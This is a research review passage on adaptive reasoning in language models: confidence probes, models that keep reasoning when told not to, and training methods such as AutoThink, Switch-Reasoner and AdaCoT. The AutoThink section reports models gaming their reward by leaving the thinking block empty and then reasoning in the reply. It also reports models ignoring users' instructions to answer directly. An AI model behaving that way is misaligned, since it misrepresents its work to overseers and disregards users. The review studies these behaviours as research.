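The evidence suggests that activations contain information about success that models don't report when asked. The probes usually beat formulas trained on the same results using words and length, and Zhu and colleagues' network identified most of the hard MMBench questions that the model rated easy.

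*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) shows that models can learn to report such information. A linear probe applied to the model's hidden states just before the answer was far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. After fine-tuning on the probe's scores, the models stated well-calibrated confidence. For Qwen, these scores were better training targets than the model's measured accuracy, as expected if the model already had the information and only had to learn to express it. The experiments cover factual and multiple-choice questions, and neither the probe nor the fine-tuned models detected wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

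The rival explanation is that the probe learns about the model's failures from the labels. The activations may represent only ordinary features of a question, such as its topic, the number of steps or the size of the text in an image. Training the probe on thousands of answers labelled right or wrong can identify which of those features go with failure for this model. When prompted, the model has the same features but no access to the labels.

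Self-Route provides some of the best evidence for this explanation. When He and colleagues trained the probe only on GSM8K, which lacks a wide range of difficulty, the Qwen3-8B system's score on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7 to 33.3 percent. The model and its activations were the same, so the probe's skill depended heavily on which outcomes it was trained on. Similarly, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained a probe on MATH for the distilled 7B model, and it scored 0.74 on MATH but 0.52, close to chance, on GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, the MATH probe scored 0.72 on GSM8K, not far below the 0.77 of a probe trained on GSM8K. This suggests at least some models have a more general signal.

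One way to test the rival explanation would be to train a probe on one model's activations to predict a different model's failures. If it did as well as a probe trained on the second model's own activations, the information would be about the questions rather than the model. Zhu and colleagues applied a network trained on Qwen2.5-7B directly to Llama-3.1-8B, and it scored about 0.5. But the two models arrange their activations differently, so this transfer would probably fail under either explanation.

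The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the model already has the signal, a better-worded prompt might elicit it, and the tests so far can't rule that out. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence changes with the wording of the prompt, while most benchmarks try only one wording. If the knowledge comes from the labels instead, a prompt would have to include a record of the model's own successes and failures. In the test by Barkan and colleagues, eight such outcomes didn't make models better at picking tasks, but the MATH probes learned from 6,000 problems.

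## Can a model carry out its own decision not to reason?

A model that correctly judges a problem to be easy saves no computation if it reasons anyway. Earlier results suggested that models have trouble acting on such judgments. Qwen-2.5-VL almost never left its thinking block empty when it was given that option in the prompt, and Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly acted on effort ratings, even though they partly predicted its errors.

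In October 2026, Lei and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a decision not to reason, separately from whether they can make that decision. They told models to answer every question directly and checked the replies. Many models still reasoned in the visible text, a behavior the researchers call thinking inertia.

### How to tell whether a reply contains reasoning

Because a model can still reason after an empty thinking block, and a short reply can hold the whole solution in one equation, Lei and colleagues separate the final answer from the text before it and take three measurements:

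- The answer-only rate is the share of replies that contain a readable final answer and nothing else.
- Relevance is the similarity between the question and the text before the answer, as scored by an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. A reply with no such text scores 0.
- The explicit inference rate is the share of replies with at least one reasoning step before the answer, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 judges this without seeing the final answer or the name of the model.

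The paper illustrates the measures with the sum 42 + 79. The wording of the replies below is invented.

| Reply | Answer only? | Relevance | Explicit inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | Yes | 0 | No |
| Let me think about this. The answer is 121. | No | Low | No |
| This asks for the sum of two two-digit numbers: 121. | No | High | No |
| 40 + 70 = 110 and 2 + 9 = 11, so 121. | No | High | Yes |

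Only the last reply contains reasoning, though a length limit would treat it much like the third. Relevance is the least informative measure. One real reply scored 0.31 for relevance even though its only text before the answer was "The correct answer is:". The explicit inference rate is more trustworthy because five people who labelled 600 replies agreed with GPT-5.5 on an average of 98.8 percent of them.

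### Six models under six conditions

The models were Qwen3 with 4, 32 and 235 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They answered yes/no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA), multiple-choice questions (MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro) and open-ended mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH). There were six conditions:

1. Thinking mode.
2. No-thinking mode with no further instruction.
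3. No-thinking mode with "Think step by step."
4. No-thinking mode with a mild instruction that allows a very short lead-in but no explanation.
5. No-thinking mode with a strict instruction: "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."
6. No-thinking mode with the reply already begun, so that the model continues from "The answer is" and an open answer box.

The table gives the explicit inference rate, in percent, over all six models.

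| Answer format | No-thinking mode | With the strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended | 99.7 | 62.0 |

The two smaller Qwen models answered the full test sets, while the others answered only samples, so these rates are weighted towards the smaller models. But the larger models also reasoned on open-ended problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 99.9 percent of its replies with thinking disabled.

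Models usually followed prompts to reason better than prompts not to. In no-thinking mode, Qwen3-32B answered 79.2 percent of MMLU questions with the letter alone. Adding "Think step by step" cut that to 1.2 percent, while accuracy rose only from 82.7 to 84.1 percent. GPT-5.4 was the main exception. When asked to reason, it still mostly gave only the answer to yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

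### Obedience costs accuracy on open-ended problems

Only five of the models can fully disable thinking, because Gemini's lowest setting is "minimal". On open-ended problems, the strict instruction raised the average answer-only rate of those five from near zero to about 40 percent and cut their accuracy by about 15 points. No single model behaved much like that average. The next table gives answer-only rates under the strict instruction, in percent, and changes in accuracy relative to no-thinking mode, in points.

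| Model | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, accuracy | MATH, answer only | MATH, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | +0.1 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2 | −49.0 | 26.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5 | +0.9 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8 | −25.1 | 60.9 | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | −22.7 | 99.8 | −28.5 |

The smallest and largest Qwen models did not follow the instruction and kept their accuracy. The others followed it more often and lost accuracy. But on yes/no questions, all five followed it almost every time, and their accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points. Multiple-choice results fell in between, with losses of up to 4.6 points on MMLU and 11.3 on MMLU-Pro.

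The GSM8K result exposes a weakness in any prompt that contrasts "easy" with "hard" questions. Qwen3-32B solved 93.4 percent of these problems in no-thinking mode, so it could reasonably call them easy. But it still wrote a few lines of working, and without them its accuracy fell to 44.4 percent. If a model judges such a problem easy and follows the prompt exactly, it will often be wrong.

A stricter instruction not to reason isn't always more effective. On MATH, Qwen3-32B's score fell 35.4 points with the mild instruction and only 6.2 with the strict one, apparently because the model more often worked the problem out despite the strict one.

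Ariel and colleagues found a similar problem in 29 open models. When told not to show any working "under any circumstances", the models still wrote more than 16 tokens on a third of GSM8K problems. Including examples in the prompt worked better. With an ordinary request for the answer alone, 43.7 percent of replies were long. Adding five questions with bare answers cut that share to 4.0 percent, but also lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average.

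### Starting the reply for the model

The sixth condition leaves the model no room to reason before its first answer. Lei and colleagues tested it on the Qwen models and DeepSeek and scored only the answer in the first box. Compared with no-thinking mode, average accuracy fell from 83.9 to 74.7 percent on yes/no questions, from 77.7 to 59.9 on multiple choice, and from 83.8 to 32.8 on open-ended problems. Some of the drop is due to formatting, because DeepSeek left the first box without a usable answer in a third of its replies.

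Even then, some models reasoned. Qwen3-4B reasoned after its first answer on 98.9 percent of open-ended problems, and only 18.6 percent of those first answers were right. Qwen3-235B answered "yes" to a question about a crab on a king-sized mattress, then compared the sizes and changed its answer to "no". On a GSM8K problem, it wrote the whole calculation, 170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160, inside the answer box.

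This method requires control over the start of the reply, which many commercial services don't offer. Putting the same opening at the end of the user's message instead had little effect. On GSM8K, the three Qwen models never gave a bare answer, and their accuracy was as high as in ordinary no-thinking mode.

### The same question in a different format

The yes/no benchmarks differ from the mathematics benchmarks in both content and format. To separate the effects of the two, Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numeric answers in two forms. One was a yes/no question about whether a proposed answer was correct, and the other was the original question without the options. The figures are percentages for Qwen3-32B, and all columns except the last are for no-thinking mode without further instructions.

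| Format | Answer only | Explicit inference | Accuracy | Accuracy with the strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 62.5 | 36.9 | 78.9 | 69.6 |
| Multiple choice | 10.5 | 87.0 | 77.8 | 52.9 |
| Open-ended | 0.0 | 90.1 | 52.6 | 40.4 |

The format therefore affects whether a model answers directly, even when the problem is the same. A developer who counts direct answers across a mix of formats could mistake the effect of format for a response to difficulty. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-4B, which directly answered 12.1 percent of the yes/no versions and 3.7 percent of the multiple-choice versions.

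A format that makes direct answers more common doesn't remove the need for reasoning. With the strict instruction, Qwen3-4B answered nearly all the yes/no versions directly, and its accuracy fell from 81.2 to 60.4 percent, not far above guessing. Qwen3-32B lost more accuracy on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. The losses on BoolQ and StrategyQA were probably small because few of their questions need a calculation.

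### Reasoning behind an empty thinking block

Many studies, including *When2Think*, count a response as no-thinking if its thinking block is empty. If the model reasons in its reply instead, this count overstates how often the model skipped reasoning.

The most extreme case is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested after the first stage of AutoThink training in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*. On AIME 2024, the model left the thinking block empty in 22.8 percent of responses. Those responses averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 when the block was filled. If the two groups of problems would otherwise have needed equally long reasoning, the empty blocks saved only about 2 percent of tokens overall. In one response with an empty block, the model went on to write "Wait" and "Alternatively", produced a second closing marker, and then gave the correct answer.

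This happens because AutoThink rewards a correct answer more after an empty block than after a filled one, so a model gets the most reward by closing the block and then reasoning. Gan and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for overlong no-thinking responses. It left the block empty in 1.7 percent of its AIME 2024 responses, and those averaged 995 tokens. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) raises a related concern, that training can improve no-thinking scores by drawing on reasoning the model could already do in thinking mode.

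Official no-thinking modes have the same problem in a milder form. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, an automatic judge found reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of the no-thinking replies from three Qwen3 models. The prompt may have encouraged this, since the paper's example asks the model to reason step by step. The reasoning was mostly straightforward working, with little second-guessing. Across all its MATH-500 replies, Qwen3-8B used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times in no-thinking mode and 83,703 times in thinking mode.

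*AdaptThink* (2025) checks for hidden reasoning by searching for such words. This would detect the relocated reasoning in AutoThink but miss an ordinary calculation. The explicit inference rate would include the calculation, but it counts one equation the same as 10,000 tokens of deliberation.

Vision-language models also sometimes include reasoning in their final replies in no-thinking mode. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked replies for draft analysis, self-correction and similar traces, but did not count concise explanations. Such traces appeared in 47 percent of no-thinking replies from Kimi-K2.6, 30 percent from Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.3 percent from GPT-5.5. The researchers chose image questions likely to provoke these failures, so rates in everyday use are probably lower.

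### A fault, or a sensible way to keep accuracy?

Some of this persistence is useful. On MMLU's four-option questions, Qwen3-32B in no-thinking mode answered with the letter alone on 95.5 percent of humanities questions but only 36.4 percent of science and mathematics questions. The strict instruction lowered its score by 0.3 points in the humanities and 7.3 points in science and mathematics. Without being asked to judge difficulty, the model had mostly reserved written working for subjects where it helped. But on a set of questions about moral scenarios, it always answered with the letter alone and scored 58.8 percent, compared with 73.0 percent in thinking mode.

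Brief working also uses few tokens for the accuracy it adds. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which doesn't have to write its tokens in order. When told to give only the answer, the model complied fully, typically wrote 4 tokens, and solved 45.7 percent of a set of GSM8K problems. When the prompt specified only the form of the final answer, it typically wrote 277 tokens and solved 77.7 percent. Each additional correct answer took roughly 850 extra tokens, compared with about 28,000 for the Qwen thinking mode discussed earlier. By the decision rule, the working is worthwhile unless a correct answer is worth very little.

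However, preserving accuracy doesn't seem to be why models reason when told not to. Qwen3-32B followed the instruction on 93 percent of GSM8K problems, even though its accuracy fell by 49 points. Habits from training are a more likely explanation, and they can persist even when they don't help. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) separates the thinking and no-thinking modes within the model's architecture. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, this shortened no-thinking replies on MMLU from 189 to 117 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 75.6 percent.

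Disobeying the instruction is also a fault when the user has a good reason for it, such as a program that can read only a bare answer. With a self-selection prompt, the harm depends on how much the model writes. If it calls a problem easy and then adds three lines of working, it uses few extra tokens and may avoid a mistake, but if it closes the thinking block and then writes 10,000 tokens, deciding not to reason has saved almost nothing.

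All these tests measure visible text. A model that writes only "121" has still computed the sum in its activations, and a commercial model may also have reasoned in a hidden block. GPT-5.4 probably didn't, given how much accuracy it lost. Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Lei and colleagues never counted its replies as answer-only, probably because they also check for signs of hidden reasoning, and its accuracy rose by up to 22 points under the strict instruction. Better formatting may explain part of that rise, since Gemini often failed to put its answer in the required box. For models whose reasoning can't be switched off, billed reasoning tokens are a better measure of what an instruction saved than reply length.

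## What does training add, and what can an instruction still do afterwards?

A model that follows a prompt gets no feedback on its choices, so it can't learn from the times it skipped reasoning and answered wrongly. Tu and colleagues think this is why their prompts failed to make the model reason more on harder problems. Reinforcement learning supplies this feedback. The model answers thousands of questions, some with reasoning and some without, and training makes the choices that worked well more likely.

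Most of the studies below use GRPO or a close variant. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's average. Training then makes responses that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The model can learn from this comparison which mode works better on a question only if the group contains both direct and reasoned responses.

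### AutoThink's rewards

AutoThink gives these rewards:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | +2 | −1 |
| Reasoning first | +1 | 0 |

As before, let p₀ be the probability of a correct answer without reasoning and p₁ the probability with it. The expected reward is 2p₀ − (1 − p₀) = 3p₀ − 1 for a direct answer and p₁ for reasoning. Answering directly therefore pays when

p₀ > (1 + p₁) / 3.

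If reasoning always succeeds, direct answers get a higher expected reward than reasoning when they are right more than two thirds of the time. If reasoning succeeds half the time, that threshold falls to one half. The next table applies the rewards to the four invented questions used earlier and compares the result with the decision rule, using a value of 20,000 tokens for a correct answer.

| Question | p₀ | p₁ | Reward, direct | Reward, reasoning | Rewards favour | Decision rule |
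|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.94 | 0.99 | Direct | Direct |
| Helped by reasoning | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.90 | Reasoning | Reasoning |
| Hopeless either way | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.94 | 0.03 | Reasoning | Direct |
| Harmed by reasoning | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | Direct | Direct |

Reasoning has no benefit on questions the model will fail either way, but the rewards still favor it, because a wrong direct answer loses a point and a wrong reasoned answer loses nothing. The model therefore learns to choose reasoning based more on difficulty than on benefit. The rewards also don't depend on length, so 12,000 tokens of reasoning get the same reward as 400.

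### Why training collapses into one mode

With these rewards alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model soon reasoned on every problem, and its accuracy before training suggests why. Across the five mathematics benchmarks, it was right 48.6 percent of the time with reasoning and 37.5 percent with NoThinking, which gives expected rewards of 0.49 and 0.13. The expected reward was higher for direct answers on MATH, the easiest set, but higher for reasoning on the other four. A model that can't yet tell easy problems from hard ones therefore gets the highest expected reward by always reasoning. Once it does, the groups contain no direct answers, so the algorithm can't compare them with reasoned ones.

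When Tu and colleagues added a reward for brevity, the model collapsed the other way and stopped reasoning altogether.

Their remedy is to penalize reasoning when too many responses use it. Let z be the share of responses in a training batch that use reasoning. When z is above one half, the penalty is δ = 2(z − 0.5). A correct reasoned answer then earns 1 − δ instead of 1, and a wrong one earns −δ instead of 0, so the expected reward for reasoning falls from p₁ to p₁ − δ. If 80 percent of responses use reasoning, δ is 0.6, and with the averages above, reasoning would earn −0.11, less than the 0.13 for direct answers. A similar penalty applies to direct answers when they dominate.

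The penalty is the same for every problem in the batch, so the model can't learn from it which problems need reasoning. It only keeps both modes in use, so that the model can learn this from comparisons within each group.

Training has three stages, and the balancing term operates only in the first. The second uses the plain rewards and allows longer responses, to improve accuracy in both modes. The third adjusts the rewards slightly for length. A correct answer loses about 0.05 if it is one standard deviation longer than the other correct answers to the same problem, and a wrong answer gains about as much for being longer than the other wrong ones. Rewarding longer wrong answers encourages the model to keep trying on problems it fails, which is the opposite of DiffAdapt's "fail fast" strategy.

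### What AutoThink achieved

The table shows averages over the five benchmarks for the 1.5B model. ThinkPrune, a competing method, trains a model to reason more briefly on every problem.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, full reasoning | 48.6 | 10,633 |
| AutoThink after stage 1 | 45.6 | 6,465 |
| AutoThink after stage 2 | 51.4 | 7,295 |
| AutoThink after stage 3 | 51.7 | 5,108 |
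| ThinkPrune, 4,000-token version | 49.8 | 4,943 |

The final model was 3.1 points more accurate than the untrained one and used less than half as many tokens. It also decided whether to reason based on difficulty, which the prompts had not achieved. On MATH-500, it was right 90.1 percent of the time when it answered directly and 56.4 percent when it reasoned first. Given its overall score of 84.0 percent, it must have skipped the thinking block in about 82 percent of responses, and it evidently kept the block mostly for problems that were hard for it.

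It is less clear how much this choosing contributed. Choosing at random between the untrained model's two modes would score 41.0 percent with the same number of tokens, 10.7 points less than AutoThink. But the training also changed how the model answers. When Tu and colleagues gave the trained model an already closed thinking block, it scored 50.9 percent with 4,722 tokens, nearly as well as when it chose whether to think. Much of that score probably came from reasoning in the reply, which AutoThink's rewards encourage.

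ThinkPrune is a stricter comparison because it shortens reasoning on every problem instead of choosing when to reason. AutoThink beat it by 1.9 points on this model with about the same number of tokens. On DeepScaleR, the stronger 1.5B model, AutoThink scored 55.7 percent with 4,893 tokens. A version of ThinkPrune with shorter reasoning scored 55.4 percent with 3,200, so reasoning briefly on every problem was more efficient there.

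The training used 40,000 math problems. On four nodes of Nvidia H100 chips, it took up to a day for a 1.5B model and two and a half days for a 7B model.

### Training can't reward what never happens

The ellipsis already made the distilled models skip reasoning some of the time, which gave AutoThink's training a behaviour to amplify. Skywork hardly ever skipped reasoning at first, but even that was enough for training to build on, and its direct answers increased sharply between steps 100 and 200.

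Qwen-2.5-VL almost never left its thinking block empty, so reinforcement learning would have had almost no empty blocks to reward. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model first with thought dropout, which replaced the reasoning in a random half of the training examples with a blank line. This taught the model that it could leave the block empty, but not when to do so.

The researchers chose the examples at random because they couldn't know in advance which questions a particular model could answer directly. The model then had to learn this through reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers in the right format. For the counting and geometry tasks, the model itself wrote the reasoning in the fine-tuning examples after seeing the correct answers.

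The table compares the result with ordinary GRPO, which trained the model to reason every time. The AITZ figures are the share of phone actions with the right type and details, and the number of tokens used per task rather than per response.

| Task and model | Always reasoning | With thought dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR counting, 3B | 93.5% (227 tokens) | 98.5% (28) |
| GeoQA geometry, 3B | 37% (272) | 51% (96) |
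| GeoQA geometry, 7B | 44% (1,069) | 61% (112) |
| AITZ phone actions, 3B | 59% (3,664) | 59% (922) |
| AITZ phone actions, 7B | 23% (3,272) | 45% (908) |

The geometry gains are the least trustworthy. Wang and colleagues tested the model on the same 1,000 GeoQA problems they had trained it on. Thought dropout also added a round of fine-tuning on examples with answers, which the comparison model didn't get on this task. The model could have memorised some answers and given them without reasoning.

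The phone task is a fairer test, because both versions had a round of fine-tuning first and the evaluation included types of app absent from training. There the 3B model used a quarter of the tokens and was just as accurate. The counting result also held on unfamiliar images. On Super-CLEVR, which has more complex objects, the model with thought dropout scored 62.8 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for the one that always reasoned.

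Even so, these results mainly show that the model learned to skip reasoning. It skipped more often as training went on, whether the fine-tuning had blanked out 20, 50 or 80 percent of the thoughts. It averaged 28 tokens on CLEVR, so it can have reasoned about only a few of the images. On the two CLEVR images described earlier, the model reasoned only about the crowded one, but Wang and colleagues don't plot its skipping against difficulty.

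### Always reasoning, or never

Training a model on answers with and without reasoning doesn't always make it use both modes. In the *Omni-AutoThink* study, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their audio model on easy questions with only the answers and hard questions with reasoning. The model then never reasoned. Ordinary GRPO on the same data had the same result. Yang and colleagues suggest this happened because the model scored better without reasoning and because the labels "easy" and "hard" went out of date as it improved.

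On a wider mix of tasks, the model trained with ordinary GRPO collapsed into reasoning on 100 percent of text questions and on none that came with sound or images.

Their solution was to force a comparison on every question by starting half the responses in each group with an open thinking block and the other half with a closed one. They then applied the same four rewards as AutoThink. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the resulting model reasoned. The base model nearly always solves level 1 questions, and even a strong reasoning model usually fails level 5 questions.

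| Input | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 39 | 45 | 52 | 50 | 53 |
| Text and audio | 17 | 37 | 60 | 69 | 71 |
| Text and images | 52 | 67 | 69 | 72 | 64 |
| Text, audio and images | 16 | 24 | 35 | 30 | 23 |

Reasoning clearly follows difficulty on audio questions but only weakly on text. A collapse isn't always bad for accuracy. The collapsed model reasoned on every text question and got 82 percent right, while the adaptive model got 66 percent. On audio questions, the adaptive model got 73 percent right and the collapsed model got 64 percent.

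In *Switch-Reasoner*, Fang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3-VL models on 11 visual tasks. They rewarded the choice of whether to reason according to how much reasoning helped rather than how difficult the problem was. A prompt tells the model to answer directly if it can do so reliably and otherwise to call a tool named "require_think", which only returns a request to reason.

During training, the model also answers each question four times in each mode, with reasoning and directly. If reasoning raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, the model gets a small reward for calling the tool. If direct answers succeed at least three times out of four and beat reasoning by at least 25 points, the model gets a small reward for not calling the tool. A second mechanism penalises a mode that accounts for more than 80 percent of responses and is less accurate than the other,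 or that accounts for more than 98 percent regardless of accuracy.

Four attempts give a noisy estimate. If both modes succeed half the time on a question, chance will make reasoning look at least 50 points better in about 14 percent of cases. The rule also gives no reward for skipping reasoning on questions the model always solves in both modes, where skipping is safest. When Fang and colleagues relaxed the rule to cover such questions, the 4B model's thinking rate fell from 52 to 13 percent, but its average score also fell, from 71.6 to 68.3.

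At the default settings, the 4B model scored 71.6, compared with 70.7 for a version trained to reason every time and 65.0 for one trained never to reason. Without the comparisons on individual questions, the 4B model reasoned on 86 percent of questions and scored 70.8.

Much of this success could come from recognising the type of task. Reasoning raised the 4B model's mathematics score by 28.5 points and its scores on the other groups of tasks by less than one point each. The published averages imply that always reasoning on the two mathematics sets and never on the other nine would score 70.2. Switch-Reasoner scored 1.4 points higher, which may come from choosing problem by problem, but it scored 4.7 points below constant reasoning on mathematics, so it skipped reasoning on some problems that needed it.

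The thinking rate was also unstable. Changing the reward weights to favour direct answers should have lowered it, but the 4B model reasoned on 74 percent of questions instead of 52.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Ada-RS* when they trained Qwen3-8B, which already had two modes, as a shopping assistant that has to call the right tool, such as a product search, with the right details. After preference training with a simple rule that favoured correct responses and then shorter ones, the model reasoned on every request.

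The reward is 1 for a correct tool call and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty of α × s × t. Here t is the number of sentences of reasoning, s is the model's success rate on that request, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.01, ten sentences of reasoning lower the reward by 0.1 on a request the model always gets right and by 0.02 on one it gets right a fifth of the time. The system then trains mostly on high-reward responses, or on pairs of responses with a large difference in reward.

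| Training | Accuracy (%) | Thinking rate (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, no stabilising term | 63.8 | 100 | 452 |
| Preference training, stabilising term | 89.2 | 6.1 | 88 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.001 | 73.4 | 94.0 | 119 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.005 | 88.0 | 4.2 | 82 |

The stabilising term directly raises the probability of the preferred response. Without it, preference training only widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, which can happen even as both become less likely. That may be why the model trained without the term did so badly.

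The successful versions almost never reasoned. After preference training, the model reasoned on 6 percent of requests and wrote about 15 tokens each time, too few to do much. After reinforcement learning, it wrote roughly 900 tokens on 4 percent of requests, which looks more like a real choice. Ge and colleagues don't report whether those were the requests that needed reasoning.

### Instructions that override a learned choice

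After a model has learned to choose when to reason, an instruction can still change what it does. The clearest case is *AdaCoT* (Lou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which trained a large in-house ByteDance model to make this choice.

The researchers first had a separate model label each request by whether it needed a chain of thought, using a set of written principles. They fine-tuned the main model on these examples, then trained it by reinforcement learning with one penalty for omitting reasoning and another for overusing it. By changing the two penalties, they produced four versions that reasoned on 43 to 68 percent of questions across 15 benchmarks. These versions had average scores from 59.7 to 64.4, compared with 65.0 for a model that always reasoned and 47.7 for one that never did.

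One version reasoned on 53 percent of questions and scored 62.8, about 6 points more than a random mixture of the two fixed models that reasoned equally often. Some of that gain comes from telling benchmarks apart, since it reasoned on every AIME problem and on under 1 percent of short factual questions. Within the MATH benchmark, it beat the mixture by 2.7 points, while the version that reasoned least scored half a point below the mixture.

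AdaCoT's training also collapsed during a stage devoted to mathematics. Reasoning nearly always helps there, so the model learned to reason on practically everything. AdaCoT prevented this by excluding one token from that stage's training, the one just after the opening marker, which in effect determines whether the model reasons.

To let users override the learned choice, Lou and colleagues added system prompts that meant "always reason" or "never reason" to some training examples, and penalised responses that disobeyed them. With the "always reason" prompt, all four versions reasoned on every benchmark question. They scored 64.8 to 65.7, about the same as the model that had always reasoned, so learning to skip reasoning had not made them worse at it.

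This instruction works so well because the model was trained to follow it, as Qwen3 was trained to follow its "/think" flag. It also means the model doesn't choose whether to reason, since whoever writes the system prompt has already decided that every question deserves reasoning.

Ordinary phrases were less dependable. In one experiment, Lou and colleagues fine-tuned the model to begin with a short remark on whether the question was straightforward or complex. Users could then influence whether it reasoned with phrases such as "please think step-by-step" or "give a direct answer", though not in every case. The remark also raised the agreement between the model's choices and the labels from 79.5 to 85.8 percent on 1,000 everyday requests. But those labels came from the written principles and a human check, so they don't show that reasoning would have improved the answers.

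The researchers left the remark out of later training because generating it takes extra computation. In tests on real traffic, one of the trained versions reasoned on only 3 percent of requests from phones, so generating a remark for every request would have used up much of the computation saved by skipping reasoning on the rest.

Training can also make a model less responsive to its prompt. A closed thinking block cut the 1.5B model's tokens by 76 percent before AutoThink training, but by only 8 percent afterwards.

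### Steering the models now in use

Anthropic trains its current Claude models to decide on each request whether to think, and describes that decision as "promptable". But Anthropic tells developers to set the effort level first, and to add prompt instructions only if the model then thinks too often or too rarely. Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, and thinks on most requests that would benefit from it at high effort, which is the default on most models. No effort level guarantees that it will think on a given request.

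Developers can put guidance in the system prompt, where it applies to the whole conversation, or in a single message. Anthropic suggests "Please think hard before responding" to encourage thinking on one turn, and "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage it. It warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording and advises trying a more direct version if one phrase fails.

Anthropic reports that the discouraging phrase doesn't consistently reduce thinking on two of its newest models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. In the company's tests, the phrase did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. For both models, Anthropic recommends changing the effort level for the individual message instead, where the platform allows it.

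According to Anthropic, its system inserts the effort value into the prompt, so the model receives the setting as part of its input, just as it would a written phrase. The setting probably works better because the model has trained with it, much as gpt-oss trained with the phrase "Reasoning: low".

Other developers also rely mainly on settings:

- **OpenAI:** The effort parameter "guides the model on how much to think", in the words of OpenAI's guide. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a version of the guide from June 2026, tells developers to check which levels each model supports.
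- **Google:** The equivalent setting for Gemini is "thinkingLevel", according to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the manual for a software library that translates one effort scale for several providers. The library turns thinking off by setting a budget of zero, which only some Gemini models accept.
- **Qwen:** For Qwen3, the text command still works. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort*, a hosting company's guide, tells users to add "/no_think" to their latest message, and notes that the reply may still contain an empty reasoning block. The newer Qwen3.5 has no such command.

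A plainly worded instruction can still have a large effect on how many tokens OpenAI's models use. The software company Raindrop added a sentence to its prompts asking GPT-5.6 Sol to think hard and check its work. Total token use rose from 212 to 320 at low effort and from 283 to 422 at maximum effort. In that test, the sentence increased token use by about 50 percent at either setting, while switching from low to maximum effort without it increased token use by 33 percent. The instruction "Keep your reasoning brief" usually reduced token use.

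These totals are small, so the requests were probably easy, leaving the effort level little effect. The totals also measure how much the model wrote, not whether the extra reasoning improved its answers.

### Moving a threshold or creating a judgment

An instruction such as "When in doubt, respond directly" can make a trained model reason less without making it better at identifying which questions need reasoning. The figures in this invented example are the percentages of questions on which the model reasons.

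| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, no instruction | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Same model, with the instruction | 5 | 25 | 60 |

The model already reasoned more on harder questions, and the instruction only raised its threshold for reasoning. A reader who saw only the second row could wrongly attribute the pattern to the instruction.

A higher threshold can still be useful because training sets one threshold for everyone. A user who needs quick replies to routine questions can ask for less reasoning and benefit from the judgment the model has learned.

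A developer can also use an instruction to supply their own judgment of difficulty. If they write "reason about anything that involves a refund", they have already decided that refunds are hard, and the model only has to recognise them.

To show that an instruction improves the model's own judgment, an experimenter would have to hold the amount of reasoning constant. One way is to start with the questions the model chooses to reason about without the instruction, then randomly switch off reasoning on some of them until the total amount of reasoning matches the total with the instruction. If the instruction only makes the model skip reasoning at random, it will do no better than this baseline. An instruction that improves judgment should beat both this baseline and a lower effort level that uses the same amount of reasoning.

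Public results of this kind are missing for the models now in use. Anthropic advises developers to run a sample of their own traffic with and without its suggested wording and compare how often the model thinks, token use, response time and answer quality. OpenAI also recommends testing its suggested GPT-6 prompts on the developer's own workload. But Anthropic doesn't report how much its wording changes how often the model thinks, which questions the model stops reasoning about, or how many answers then go wrong. Sun and colleagues included deployed models in their tests, but those models chose an effort level in a separate call.

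Outsiders could fill part of this gap. Anthropic reports the number of thinking tokens for each request, so anyone can plot that number against problem difficulty, with and without an instruction. Measuring the benefit of reasoning is harder because it requires answers from the same model with reasoning off. Users can turn reasoning off in Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, but not in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

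Even a complete set of such measurements wouldn't show where the judgment came from. To find out, researchers would need to give the same instruction to a version of the model from before it learned to choose how much to reason. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released such a version of these models.
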